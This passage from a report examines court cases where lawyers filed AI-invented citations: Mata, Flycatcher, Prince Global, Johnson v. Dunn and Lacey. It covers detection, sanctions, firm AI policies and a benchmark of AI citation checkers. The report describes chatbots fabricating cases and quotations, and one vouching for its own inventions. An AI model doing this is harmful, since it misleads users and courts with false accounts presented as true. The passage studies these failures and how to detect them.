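LoDuca had been at the firm since 1996 and had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. He testified that before signing the brief he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He read none of the cases, and nothing suggests that he asked how Schwartz had found them. The brief was an affirmation, a New York form of sworn statement, so LoDuca declared its contents true under penalty of perjury.

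Schwartz tried to protect LoDuca by swearing in the May affidavit that he "had no role in performing the research" and did not know how it was done. This helps LoDuca against a charge of deliberate fraud, but under Rule 11 it is close to an admission that he had violated the rule, because he had signed the filing. Castel held that signing after an inadequate inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. LoDuca also knew that Schwartz was working outside his field and that the firm's research tools were limited.

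LoDuca then had further chances to discover the fabrication. Avianca's reply came to him because he was the plaintiff's only lawyer formally on the case. He forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it. The April orders named LoDuca personally, but he testified that he only passed them to Schwartz. Schwartz said that he took the finished April affidavit to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away, and that LoDuca looked it over and signed it. The affidavit stated that one of the cases could not be found and that the others might be incomplete. LoDuca testified that he understood this to be the best Schwartz could find, and that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

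Each warning thus reached LoDuca first, and he passed it to Schwartz, who already believed the cases were real. Two lawyers were nominally responsible for the brief, but in practice only Schwartz was, since LoDuca was involved only because Schwartz could not appear in that court. LoDuca would have missed cases invented by a dishonest junior just as easily, so his failure did not depend on misunderstanding AI.

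### How good an excuse ignorance was

*Mata* is unusually well documented, with the chat log, sworn statements and a hearing at which Judge Castel questioned both lawyers. But the lawyers were trying to avoid a sanction when they gave their accounts, so the admissions that hurt them, such as not reading the cases and not finding Varghese, are more credible than their statements about what they believed. Castel rejected several of those statements. For instance, Schwartz had sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but under questioning he agreed that it *was* his research.

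Still, the core of Schwartz's excuse was plausible in March 2023. Maulsby and colleagues argued that the technology was new, that the press had praised it, and that the warning on ChatGPT's home page, that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", could apply to almost any web search. They knew of no earlier case like it, and Castel himself called the situation unprecedented. Legal Dive did report a warning from a lawyer at OpenAI, who told a webinar that ChatGPT was a helpful starting point for legal research but could produce inaccurate information. And even for a lawyer who did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases, it was not reasonable to cite cases unread. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Argument Against Sanctions for Lawyer's Filing of Motion That Contained AI-Hallucinated Cases* called the memorandum well argued but rejected its claim that Schwartz's reliance on ChatGPT had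 been reasonable.

Castel held that LoDuca violated Rule 11 with both the March brief and the April affidavit. For Schwartz, the violation he specified was the affidavit, which came after Schwartz had failed to find Varghese and kept quiet about it. So ignorance may explain why Schwartz wrote the brief, but it does not explain his conduct in the 71 days after the reply. Later lawyers can hardly claim ignorance even for writing such a brief, because by June 2023 Schwartz's own lawyers were complaining of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles and posts about what he had done.

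## Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue: another defendant's lawyers found what three AI reviews missed

Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner in West Hempstead, New York, filed invented cases after *Mata* and gave a different excuse from the lawyers in that case. He said that he had checked his brief with other AI tools.

Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of 19 named defendants in a suit that the toy company Flycatcher brought in December 2024 over trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods. The case went to Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who sits in the same federal court as Castel. On Friday 20 June 2025, Affable and another defendant, Top Experience Company, each asked her to dismiss the complaint. By Sunday, Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, had emailed Feldman a list of the false citations in Affable's brief.

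### A warning from the same side of the case

MacMull wanted the same result as Feldman and did not have to answer Feldman's brief. Flycatcher's lawyers did, but MacMull found the errors before those lawyers had had one working day to read it. Why he read it so closely is unknown. He may have wanted to see how its arguments fitted with Top's, or feared that a bad brief on a parallel motion would make the judge distrust his own. The brief also looked odd, with a three-page "Introduction" followed by a "Preliminary Statement" that repeated much of it. MacMull took this as a sign that a language model had written the brief. Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* names a second lawyer for Top, Brian Block, so someone other than MacMull may have run the searches.

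Most of the dates below come from Failla's *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026.

| Date | Event | Days from filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 June 2025 | Feldman files the brief with the invented cases | 0 |
| 22 June | MacMull emails Feldman a list of the false citations | 2 |
| 26 June | MacMull tells the court, and Failla orders Feldman to show cause | 6 |
| 11 July | Feldman's response wrongly attributes a quotation to *Mata* | 21 |
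| 18 July | Failla identifies the false quotation and calls a hearing | 28 |
| 8 August | Feldman files a proposed reply brief with another false citation | 49 |
| 11 August | MacMull tells the court about it | 52 |
| 22 August | Feldman testifies at the hearing | 63 |
| 5 February 2026 | Failla enters default judgment against Affable | 230 |
| 9 October 2026 | Failla orders Feldman to pay $38,877.59 | 476 |

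The detection lag for the first brief was at most two days, compared with at most 14 in *Mata*. The court learned of the problem four days after Feldman did, because MacMull gave him a chance to report it himself.

In his email, MacMull asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and explain why in a letter to the court by 5 p.m. on Monday. Otherwise, he wrote, Top's lawyers would have an ethical duty to report the errors. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had lost access to a research database. He promised to replace them but gave no date, and he attached a new draft for MacMull to "run". MacMull took this as a request to do Feldman's cite-check. He refused, but gave Feldman another day. On Tuesday Feldman falsely claimed that he had already notified the court. When MacMull asked for proof, Feldman criticised him for refusing to review the draft and referred him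 to the professional rules on courtesy. MacMull wrote to Failla on Thursday.

The safe harbor does not cover letters, so MacMull could have written to Failla at once. The four days he waited probably did no harm, because she did not rule on the motions to dismiss until February. But if Feldman had sent his own letter on Monday, the case might never have entered the public record.

Failla issued her order to show cause on the day MacMull's letter arrived. In the *Order* (2025), she expressed dismay at the false citations and at Feldman's failure to report them as soon as he knew about them.

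### Thirteen invented cases or fourteen

Accounts of the case give two figures for the invented cases. MacMull's letter listed "at least thirteen" cases that did not exist, plus eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. At the August hearing, Failla put it to Feldman that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent. He corrected her, saying, "Fourteen out of 60 cited cases." The count of 14 in her opinion came from Feldman, and it is consistent with the minimum in MacMull's letter.

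Adding the eight misquoted cases brings the total to 22 of 60, or more than a third. Misstated holdings could raise the total, but Failla gave no figure for those.

### Two more false filings

Feldman's *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) arrived a day late. It contained a long passage from *Fahrenheit 451* and compared legal writing to gardening and the work of ancient scribes. To argue that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, Feldman quoted a criticism of them as if it came from Castel's opinion.

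Three days later he filed a letter that began with a nine-line run-on sentence. The difference in style made Failla examine the response more closely. In her *Order* (2025) of 18 July, she wrote that the quotation appears nowhere in *Mata*. A Google search had led to a law firm's article about the case. This time the court detected the false quotation, at most seven days after filing.

The proposed reply brief of 8 August cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC", supposedly a 2018 federal appeals court decision. Feldman had meant *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, a decision of New York's highest court that he had cited earlier in the same case. MacMull told the court about the citation the following Monday.

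### The default judgment and the fee award

In February 2026, Failla struck Affable's motion papers and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits, with damages to be set later. The penalty fell on the client because the law generally binds a party to its lawyer's actions. In *Mata*, by contrast, the lawyers and their firm paid a total of $5,000.

Failla went so far mainly because Feldman repeated the misconduct. He had put false citations into three filings, two of them after she had ordered him to explain the first. She also found that he acted in bad faith, because he either knew his method would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would.

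Failla let MacMull apply for fees even though he had not moved for sanctions. Rule 11 would not normally allow that, but she could rely on her finding of bad faith and on a federal statute that makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs. She approved his rate of $575 an hour, then cut the fees by 10%, largely because the lawyer who owed them, a solo practitioner, had limited ability to pay. The $4,209 reduction implies fees of $42,090, or about 73 hours if he billed them all at that rate. Some of that time went into the fee application.

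Feldman objected that MacMull's work had been unnecessary. Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations in other lawyers' papers, and that the investigation had saved the court substantial time. National Law Review sees a financial incentive here for opposing lawyers to check AI-generated filings, but the incentive looks weak. It also wrongly calls MacMull the plaintiff's counsel, the usual detector of false citations, when MacMull represented another defendant.

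MacMull waited more than 15 months for the money, needed a finding of bad faith to get it, and received less than he asked for. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, adds that Feldman had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. A lawyer deciding whether to spend a Sunday looking up 60 cases could not have counted on being paid for it.

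### An internet search, then three AI reviews

Feldman explained his method under oath in August, and Failla had trouble following it. As far as she could reconstruct it, he worked in this order:

1. He started from folders of cases and excerpts that he had saved over several years, and from the cases that the parties had cited in earlier letters. Some came from Casetext, a research service that he gave up after Thomson Reuters bought it and folded it into Westlaw.
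2. He searched vLex, a cheaper service with some AI features that he got through the state bar association, and then Google Scholar and ordinary Google.
3. He ran some of the arguments through vLex again.
4. He ran the brief through Paxton AI, which he described as a cite checker.
5. He ran it "through AI to check again".

He then filed it. When Failla asked, he agreed that he had not fully cite-checked the brief himself. He knew of a bar association library with free access to Westlaw and Lexis, and said he used it when he had more time.

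The search stage also had weaknesses. vLex often gave only part of a citation, but when a full one appeared inside another decision, Feldman trusted it. If he could find only a Westlaw number for a case, he looked for other decisions that cited it. Those decisions can show what another judge thought the case held, but Feldman didn't read the case itself, which he still had to do.

Feldman suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this incoherent. She accepted only that AI had generated the citations and that he had failed to verify them, and she didn't identify which tool was responsible. The account of the three reviews therefore rests on Feldman's word. The court in *Mata* had the chat log, but Failla's opinion describes no output from Paxton AI or the final check. One of them may have raised a warning that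 Feldman ignored, although he told MacMull that his tools "did not flag the inaccuracies".

### Why agreement between tools proved so little

Checking with a second AI tool is better than asking ChatGPT whether its own case is real, as Schwartz did. (The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, also checked his drafts with other AI tools.) But how much a second or third tool helps depends on whether the tools make different mistakes.

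Suppose each of three checkers catches 80% of invented citations. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an invented citation gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so a draft would need about 1,750 invented cases for 14 to survive. If the checkers all miss the same citations, the second and third add nothing, and a draft would need only 70. If none of them looks anything up, the draft could have started with just those 14.

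Mistakes by different AI tools are unlikely to be independent. Language models learn from similar text, so if one rates a citation as plausible, another probably will too. Tools that search for cases may have the same gaps, especially for decisions that have only a Westlaw number, and a failed search doesn't show whether a case is invented or just missing from the tool's collection. In July, Feldman came close to conceding that the tools shared mistakes when he wrote that his citations had "appeared consistent across certain platforms" but were wrong when checked against authoritative sources.

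A search engine can also hide an error by returning the nearest match. To defend the false Himmelstein citation, Feldman sent Failla a Google Scholar search for "himmelstein consumer". The first result was the New York case he had meant to cite. The third was a real case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.*, but it had a different volume, page and year and concerned credit reporting. He argued that this proved his citation existed. Looking up the citation itself would have shown that it was false, because 908 F.3d 49 is a page in a criminal appeal from another circuit.

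Feldman's *Response to Letter Regarding My Reply Brief* (2025) describes the same weakness. He wrote that last-minute searches do not expose wrong Westlaw citations and often return "the correct or similar case name". He also complained that Westlaw and Lexis are closed systems, and cited an order that Westlaw had apparently misdated. The complaint about access is fair, but Failla called it a red herring in this case, since the correct Himmelstein decision is in the printed reports and the other side's brief had cited it properly.

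One lookup in a complete database is therefore a better check than agreement among several tools. The lawyer can read the case if it is there, and has a good reason to leave it out if it isn't.

### How well automated checkers perform

Feldman's case is a single example, but Liu and colleagues at Princeton measured how often AI checkers fail, using a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them, and planted errors in half. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, and only 42 of those were correct. Of the 4,499 citations in the set, 1,107 contained an error, or about a quarter, which is close to the share of invented cases in Feldman's brief.

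The researchers tested five models. In the stronger setup, the model could search legal databases and keep a written record of its tentative conclusions, which it revised after each step. GPT-5 did best, with a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%.

Recall is the share of false citations that the checker flags, so GPT-5 missed about 16 in every 100. A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, which is why researchers also measure precision, the share of flags that are right. F1 combines the two:

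F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If both published figures cover the same set of citations, GPT-5's precision was about 41%. For every 84 false citations it caught, it would also have flagged about 122 correct ones.

Results differed by type of error:

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5's recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value | Described as reliable |
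| Wrong case name | Joined one case's name to another's citation | Described as reliable |
| Wrong pincite | Changed the page, for example from 514 to 511 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misstated holding | Altered the holding, or used a model's false account of it | 83.2% |

The score for pincites is low partly because the freely available text of a decision may lack page numbers. The score for misquotations is harder to interpret. Recall was high, but Liu and colleagues still list misquotations among the errors that models struggle with, perhaps because the checkers also flagged many accurate quotations.

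These results suggest that a checker with search should have caught most of Feldman's 14 invented cases. But the test may overstate the checkers' accuracy. One planted citation was to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that does not exist, while a chatbot usually invents a volume and page that could be real. Precision would also be lower on a careful lawyer's brief, because nearly every citation is correct and most flags would be false alarms.

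Searching raised GPT-5's recall by 26.2% over its performance outside the search system, but it was slow, averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well score higher, but even a better model cannot read a paywalled decision without a subscription.

False alarms do little harm if the lawyer looks up each flagged citation before acting on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations to Make Accurate Representations"* (2026) describes what can happen when the lawyer doesn't. In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, the entertainment company Roc Nation accused a lawyer named Blackburn of filing AI-generated citations. In July 2026 he responded with a list of 40 supposedly inaccurate quotations in Roc Nation's own papers, which he had compiled with a citation-verification tool.

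One entry listed a quotation as missing from *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond*, a Supreme Court decision. The quotation was not in *Bridge*, but Roc Nation had attributed it to a different case, *Byrne v. Nezhat*, and had mentioned *Bridge* only because it later overruled part of *Byrne*. This was clear from Roc Nation's sentence. Roc Nation's lawyers had to write to the court to explain, and Magistrate Judge Jennifer Willis herself verified the quotations and citations in two of their motions.

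## Prince Global Holdings and Johnson v. Dunn: large firms whose opponents found the errors

Feldman had nobody to read his brief before he filed it. Lawyers at two large firms, Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow, filed false citations even though they had colleagues on the matter and written rules on AI. In both cases, opposing lawyers noticed the errors within about a week.

### An emergency motion with errors in 21 paragraphs

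Prince Global Holdings is a New York bankruptcy case connected with the Prince Group, whose owner faces US charges of wire fraud and money laundering. Sullivan & Cromwell represents the provisional liquidators, who took control of the companies under orders from a British Virgin Islands court. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion asking for some relief *ex parte*, which a judge can grant without first hearing the other side, and so before any opponent has read the citations supporting the request.

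Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on Saturday 18 April. In his letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), he said he had learned of the errors on Thursday evening and had called the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, on Friday to thank its lawyers for pointing them out and to apologise. Boies Schiller therefore found the errors within seven days of the filing, and the court knew within nine. The court may have known sooner, because the legal news site Legal Cheek reports that Boies Schiller also told it. According to Legal Cheek, the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

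Dietderich attached a schedule of corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some fix only a page number or a bracket, but others change the source a citation leads to or the words quoted from it. The entries for *In re Soundview Elite* change the volume, page and year of the decision and reword a quotation from it. The entry for *In re Team Systems International*, a case about a defendant who might hide assets, replaces one quotation with another. The corrected motion also drops a clause that quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", which the motion had cited as its authority for acting without notice.

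The schedule does not mark which errors came from AI. Dietderich attributed some to hallucinations and others wholly or partly to "manual error", so 21 is not a count of fabrications.

The firm required lawyers to finish two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the modules included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required them to check every citation independently. Dietderich admitted that the firm's lawyers had not followed these rules, and that its general procedure for reviewing citations had also missed the errors. He did not name the tool, the drafter or the reviewer, or describe what the review involved. The review probably did not include looking up every authority, because a reviewer who tried to open a nonexistent case would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

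The firm then reread everything else it had filed in the case and listed 21 more corrections in five documents. Most are small slips such as wrong paragraph numbers, though one passage confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. Dietderich told the judge that he did not believe any of these errors came from AI. He may well be right about most of them, but he gave no reason, and one entry leaves some doubt. A witness's declaration had cited a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report on scam compounds, and the firm corrected both subtitles but left the main titles unchanged. A language model can easily produce a plausible wrong subtitle, but so can a hurried person writing from memory. The second review covered only this case, so it doesn't show whether the same lawyers' other work contains errors.

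### Five citations in two routine motions

The law firm Butler Snow defends Alabama's prison officials. It has received more than $40 million from the state since 2020, according to *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025). One of its clients was Jefferson Dunn, a former prisons commissioner whom a prisoner, Frankie Johnson, had sued. Judge Anna Manasco's sanctions order of 23 July, *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), describes what happened.

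On 7 May 2025 the firm filed a motion for permission to question Johnson under oath before trial (a deposition). On 12 May it filed a motion to compel, asking the judge to make Johnson answer written questions and hand over documents. On 15 May, Johnson's lawyers told the court that both motions appeared to contain fabricated citations, "possibly through the use of generative artificial intelligence". They had therefore detected the problem within eight days of the first motion and three days of the second. The court ran its own searches, found no support for the citations, and issued an order to show cause the next day. On 19 May the firm's lawyers admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT.

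Johnson's lawyers had identified five false citations, four of them in the deposition motion. "Greer v. Warden" matched no case. The Westlaw number given for "Wilson v. Jackson" belonged to a maritime injury case. *United States v. Baker* was real, but it concerned a criminal sentence and had a different volume and page. The only "Kelley v. City of Birmingham" anyone could find was a 1939 appeal over a traffic offence. The fifth citation, in the motion to compel, was to a ruling on vague objections in *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.*, a real lawsuit, but nobody could find the ruling.

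Both sides accepted that Johnson would sit for a deposition and disagreed only about the date, which was not a central legal dispute. Butler Snow (2025) later argued that such motions did not need extensive citations and that its statements of the law had been correct. Manasco did not lighten the penalty for that, reasoning that doing so would tempt lawyers who are already sure of their conclusion to let AI supply the authority. But Johnson's lawyers had a practical reason to look the cases up, because three of the cited cases supposedly showed courts refusing to delay a deposition, and Johnson wanted a delay.

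### Five names and no cite-check

The five Butler Snow lawyers whose names appeared on the motions had very different parts in them:

| Lawyer | Part in the motions | What the lawyer checked or assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| William Cranford, of counsel (a senior lawyer who is not a partner) | Drafted, signed and filed both | Read the added citations for grammar and typing errors; did not normally check citations from a supervisor |
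| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added ChatGPT's citations to both drafts | Did not look them up |
| William Lunsford, partner and head of the practice group | Allowed his name on both; did not read the deposition motion and skimmed the motion to compel | Relied on Reeves's review, and expected whoever adds a citation to check it |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received copies of drafts; his name was on the deposition motion | Reviewed neither motion |
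| Lynette Potter, lawyer | Cranford put her name on the motion to compel by mistake | Did not know about either motion |

After Cranford wrote the drafts, Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points he wanted to make and added the citations to the text. He returned the second draft at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford then read the changes for typing errors, and Lunsford spent no more than about fifteen minutes on the motion to compel, mostly on the facts and the bold headings. Both men reviewed text that contained the false citation, but neither was checking whether the law was right.

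Lunsford said that he read quickly because Reeves had already reviewed the draft, and that he would have taken more care as the only reviewer. But Reeves had added the false citations during that review. The extra reviewer therefore made the motion less safe, because Lunsford relied on a check that Reeves had never done. Rank probably contributed too, since a junior lawyer who looks up a partner's citation is questioning the partner's work. Lunsford said that he would not have expected Cranford to do so.

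Lunsford told Manasco that he and Reeves took most of the authorities they added from earlier briefs in similar cases. An opponent and a judge may already have read such a citation, so it is very likely to exist, even if it does not fit the new case. It was therefore fairly safe for Cranford not to check his supervisors' additions. When Reeves took citations from ChatGPT instead, he told nobody, and Cranford did not check those either. Reeves's changes were marked in the deposition motion but arrived as plain text in the motion to compel, which made the new citation harder to spot.

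Manasco accepted none of this as an excuse. She wrote that even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the problem quickly, and criticised Lunsford for running a team in which nobody had to verify the research. She found the conduct of all three men "tantamount to bad faith". She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. She released Chism and Potter.

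### What the policy covered, and what the look-back review found

Butler Snow had emailed its lawyers about the risk of false AI output in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using a chatbot for research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Lunsford, who led Reeves's group, never received a request. Reeves did not check his results either, and the policy worked only if he took at least one of those steps.

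After the incident, the firm promised to add a step before filing in which someone confirms that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. This should catch false citations from any source, including a colleague who has not mentioned using ChatGPT. But Sullivan & Cromwell's existing procedure for reviewing citations failed, so the new step's success depends largely on whether the reviewer opens the cases.

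Butler Snow reviewed its past filings much more widely than Sullivan & Cromwell did. At the hearing on 21 May, the firm reported that it had checked its other filings in the case and nine filings from three other cases. Lunsford's answers that day appear to have alarmed the firm, and it extended the review to every case in Alabama's federal courts, and in the federal appeal court above them, where any of the five lawyers had appeared, covering all filings since April 2023. Forty court files contained citations to check. The firm's own lawyers checked them first, and the firm then paid another large firm, Morgan Lewis & Bockius, to repeat the work independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings.

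Neither firm found another fabrication. Morgan Lewis also reported finding no real authority that "did not bear on" the point for which the lawyers had cited it. That test is looser than asking whether the authority supports the point. The review did not cover state court filings. Manasco relied on the result when she decided not to suspend the three lawyers from practice in her court.

### Why one firm escaped a sanction and another did not

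Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow itself, finding that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. Eight months later, she sanctioned another firm, Burrill Watkins, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama.

Joshua Watkins, one of its partners, filed a brief with false citations just after midnight on 3 May 2025. At 4:28 that morning he emailed the judge's chambers what he called the correct version, with several citations removed or changed. He later testified that he had got up in the night and seen the errors, including material from AI. If that is true, he found the errors himself within about four and a half hours of filing. But Manasco disbelieved him on other matters, and the emailed version still contained false quotations. On 16 May, 13 days after the filing, the defendants first told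 the court that there were citations they could not verify.

Burrill Watkins argued that Watkins had hidden the problem from it. A firm escapes joint responsibility under Rule 11 only in "exceptional circumstances", and Manasco held that the firm's ignorance did not qualify. Otherwise, she reasoned, partners would have an incentive to know as little as possible about each other's cases. The firm also paid for ChatGPT accounts and encouraged its lawyers to use them. It told the court that it had required them to verify any substantive AI output, but it did not explain how it enforced this, and Manasco found no evidence of meaningful controls.

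The firm's own forensic expert found that Watkins's ChatGPT account had a standing instruction to compare any case law with Justia, a legal website, and to provide a link. Watkins had therefore asked ChatGPT to check case law that it might itself have invented.

Manasco removed both Watkins and the firm from the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions*, she ordered the firm to pay $11,453 on its own and another $35,603.90 jointly with him.

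She contrasted Burrill Watkins with Butler Snow because of their controls, but the legal test also differed. Both motions in *Johnson* were discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not apply to those. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which required something close to bad faith by the firm itself. In *Rivera* the false citations were in a response to a motion to dismiss, so Rule 11 applied and Burrill Watkins had to show why it should not be sanctioned. If Reeves had put his citations in such a brief, Butler Snow's policy might not have protected it.

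### Why large firms are rare in the record

Large firms are a small share of the firms Pfefferkorn counted, but there are other examples. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* describes Gordon Rees as the "latest and largest" firm under scrutiny in bankruptcy court at the time. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces part of the order in that case. The lawyer had insisted that her motion contained at most "citation or paraphrasing errors", but the judge found that her later filings misrepresented the law so badly that she must have acted in bad faith.

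The look-back review in *Johnson* found no further fabrications in 330 filings, even though Lunsford's group had no routine check on the authorities that supervisors added. This result gives little support to the idea that large firms check their citations better. It more likely reflects where the group got its citations. All five lawyers swore that, apart from Reeves's searches for these two motions, they had never used a public chatbot to find authorities for a court. They had an obvious motive to say so, but the review's findings are consistent with their statements. They also had Westlaw and years of old briefs, while Schwartz and Feldman turned to other tools partly because their access to databases was poor.

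If lower chatbot use explains much of the difference, large firms' advantage will shrink as they give their lawyers more AI tools. Sullivan & Cromwell already gives them to lawyers who complete its training. But one group at one firm is weak evidence about large firms in general, and Butler Snow's lawyers may have started using chatbots late.

Private correction may also keep some large firms out of the record. Lawyers who expect to face each other again have a reason to ask quietly for a correction rather than complain in a brief. But large firms often have opponents who can afford to check everything, which should expose more of their errors.

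A private warning also tends to leave a public record, because a lawyer normally has to file something to replace a paper already before the court. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) gives a California example, *Support Community v. MPH International*. The plaintiff's lawyer told the defendant's lawyer about defective citations, and the defendant's lawyer asked to withdraw the motion, but the plaintiff objected. The judge let the defendant refile the motion without the false citations, but barred it from replacing them with new authority and awarded the plaintiff fees.

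A correction can leave out the cause of the errors, as the lawyers' motion in *Lnu v. Blanche* did. Dietderich's letter mentioned AI, but Boies Schiller already knew about the errors, so a vaguer letter would have been risky.

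## Lacey v. State Farm: the judicial officer looked the cases up

In *Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Co.*, the judicial officer deciding the dispute caught the first false citations himself, within about four hours of receiving the brief. He noticed two errors at first, but about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. In *Mata*, *Flycatcher*, *Prince Global* and *Johnson*, another lawyer in the case caught the first false citations.

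Jackie Lacey, a former district attorney of Los Angeles, sued State Farm over insurance coverage. Sawicki (2025), in *Ex-LA DA's Atty's AI Use 'Affirmatively Misled' Special Master*, traces the suit to a 2020 incident in which Lacey's husband held a gun in the doorway of their home. Lacey accused the insurer of handling the claim in bad faith and wanted to see its claims adjusters' internal notes. State Farm withheld many of them, claiming privilege, which mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers.

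In January 2025 the federal trial judge gave that dispute to a special master, someone a court appoints to decide part of a case. He chose Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, and let him impose most kinds of sanctions. State Farm paid Wilner's fees at first, but Wilner could make the other side pay them.

### One afternoon, three versions of a brief

On 7 April Wilner asked both sides for a further brief on whether he should read some of the disputed documents privately before ruling. The dates below come from his sanctions order and its attachments, filed in the federal court for the Central District of California (C.D. Cal., 2025).

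| Date in 2025 | Event | Time from filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April | Trent Copeland of Ellis George, one of Lacey's two law firms, emails an AI-assisted outline to the other, K&L Gates | – |
| 14 April, about noon | Wilner receives Lacey's brief | 0 |
| 14 April, 4:06 pm | Wilner asks Lacey's lawyers about two authorities | 4 hours |
| 14 April, about 4 pm | A second version arrives, with both errors still in it | 4 hours |
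| 14 April, about 6 pm | A third version replaces those two citations and keeps other false ones | 6 hours |
| 15 April | Wilner issues an order to show cause | 1 day |
| 18 April | The lawyers disclose the use of AI and list the other errors | 4 days |
| 5 May | Wilner strikes the briefs and orders the firms to pay $31,100 | 21 days |

The detection lag was therefore about four hours at most. The person who found the fabricated citations was also deciding the dispute, so nobody had to report them to him.

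Wilner described his search in the first person, which judges rarely do. He looked up several of the brief's cases on Westlaw. One was *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real California case. The brief quoted a long sentence from it saying that an insurer's internal claims documents are not privileged unless a lawyer wrote or ordered them for the purpose of legal advice, but the decision contains no such sentence. Another was "Booth v. Allstate", quoted as holding that "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." Wilner found nothing under that citation, so he searched California and Ninth Circuit decisions for any case with both names in its title. That search also returned nothing.

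### Why he looked those cases up

Wilner wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and wanted to learn more about them. Both citations he queried appeared to strongly support Lacey on the question he had to decide. Chatbots asked for supporting law tend to produce this kind of authority. Here it worked against the lawyers, because a careful judge wants to read a ruling that seems to settle the question.

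He missed a second nonexistent case, "Davis v. City of Santa Ana", within a page of the *National Steel* quotation. He almost certainly hadn't searched for it, because he would have found nothing and presumably asked about it too. The lawyers' later list of errors gives a quotation for "Booth" but none for "Davis", so "Davis" may have interested him less.

Two of the other false quotations, attributed to *Aetna v. Superior Court* and *Lipton v. Superior Court*, were versions of the maxim that a party may not use privilege as both a sword and a shield. Lawyers repeat it constantly, so a retired magistrate judge would hardly need to open a case to learn it. Wilner didn't list every decision he opened, so he may have read one of these and missed the false quotation, but more likely he opened neither.

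Wilner probably would not have read citations on minor or familiar points that afternoon. He might have read more of them before ruling, since he was still arranging another hearing when he sent his email. Reading out of interest also checks the authorities that matter most to the ruling, but it depends on the reader's curiosity. A hurried judge could have copied the *National Steel* sentence from the brief because it answered the question neatly, and other judges have signed orders containing invented cases. Wilner wrote that he had come close to signing such an order himself.

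### State Farm's lawyers had no brief to answer

The orders and sworn statements don't show whether State Farm's lawyers noticed the false citations. Wilner mentions no complaint from them, and he asked them what their costs were although they had not requested payment. They had the brief for about four hours before his email to both sides alerted them to a problem.

State Farm's lawyers also had little reason to look up the cases. Both sides filed on the same day and Wilner had not allowed replies, so they didn't have to find the cited cases in order to answer them, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. This left Wilner as the only person whose job required him to read the brief. Lacey's lawyers later used the filing schedule in their own defence, arguing that State Farm could not have relied on the false citations or spent money answering them. Wilner gave the argument no weight because he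 was setting a sanction to deter other lawyers.

### Two errors noticed, about nine in the brief

Wilner's later count was that about nine of the 27 citations were "incorrect in some way". The lawyers' list has ten entries, which fall into three groups:

| Error | Entries on the lawyers' list | Queried by Wilner on 14 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent case | 2 | 1 ("Booth") |
| Real case, with quotation marks around words that the court did not write | 6 | 1 (*National Steel*) |
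| Real case, with only the page number wrong or missing | 2 | 0 |

The difference between nine and ten probably comes from how the minor slips were counted. Wilner considered wrong page numbers the mildest kind of error.

A simple calculation shows why catching a bad filing is much easier than catching every bad citation in it. Suppose a reader picks five of the 27 citations at random and checks each one fully. With nine wrong, the chance that all five are sound is

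(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.11

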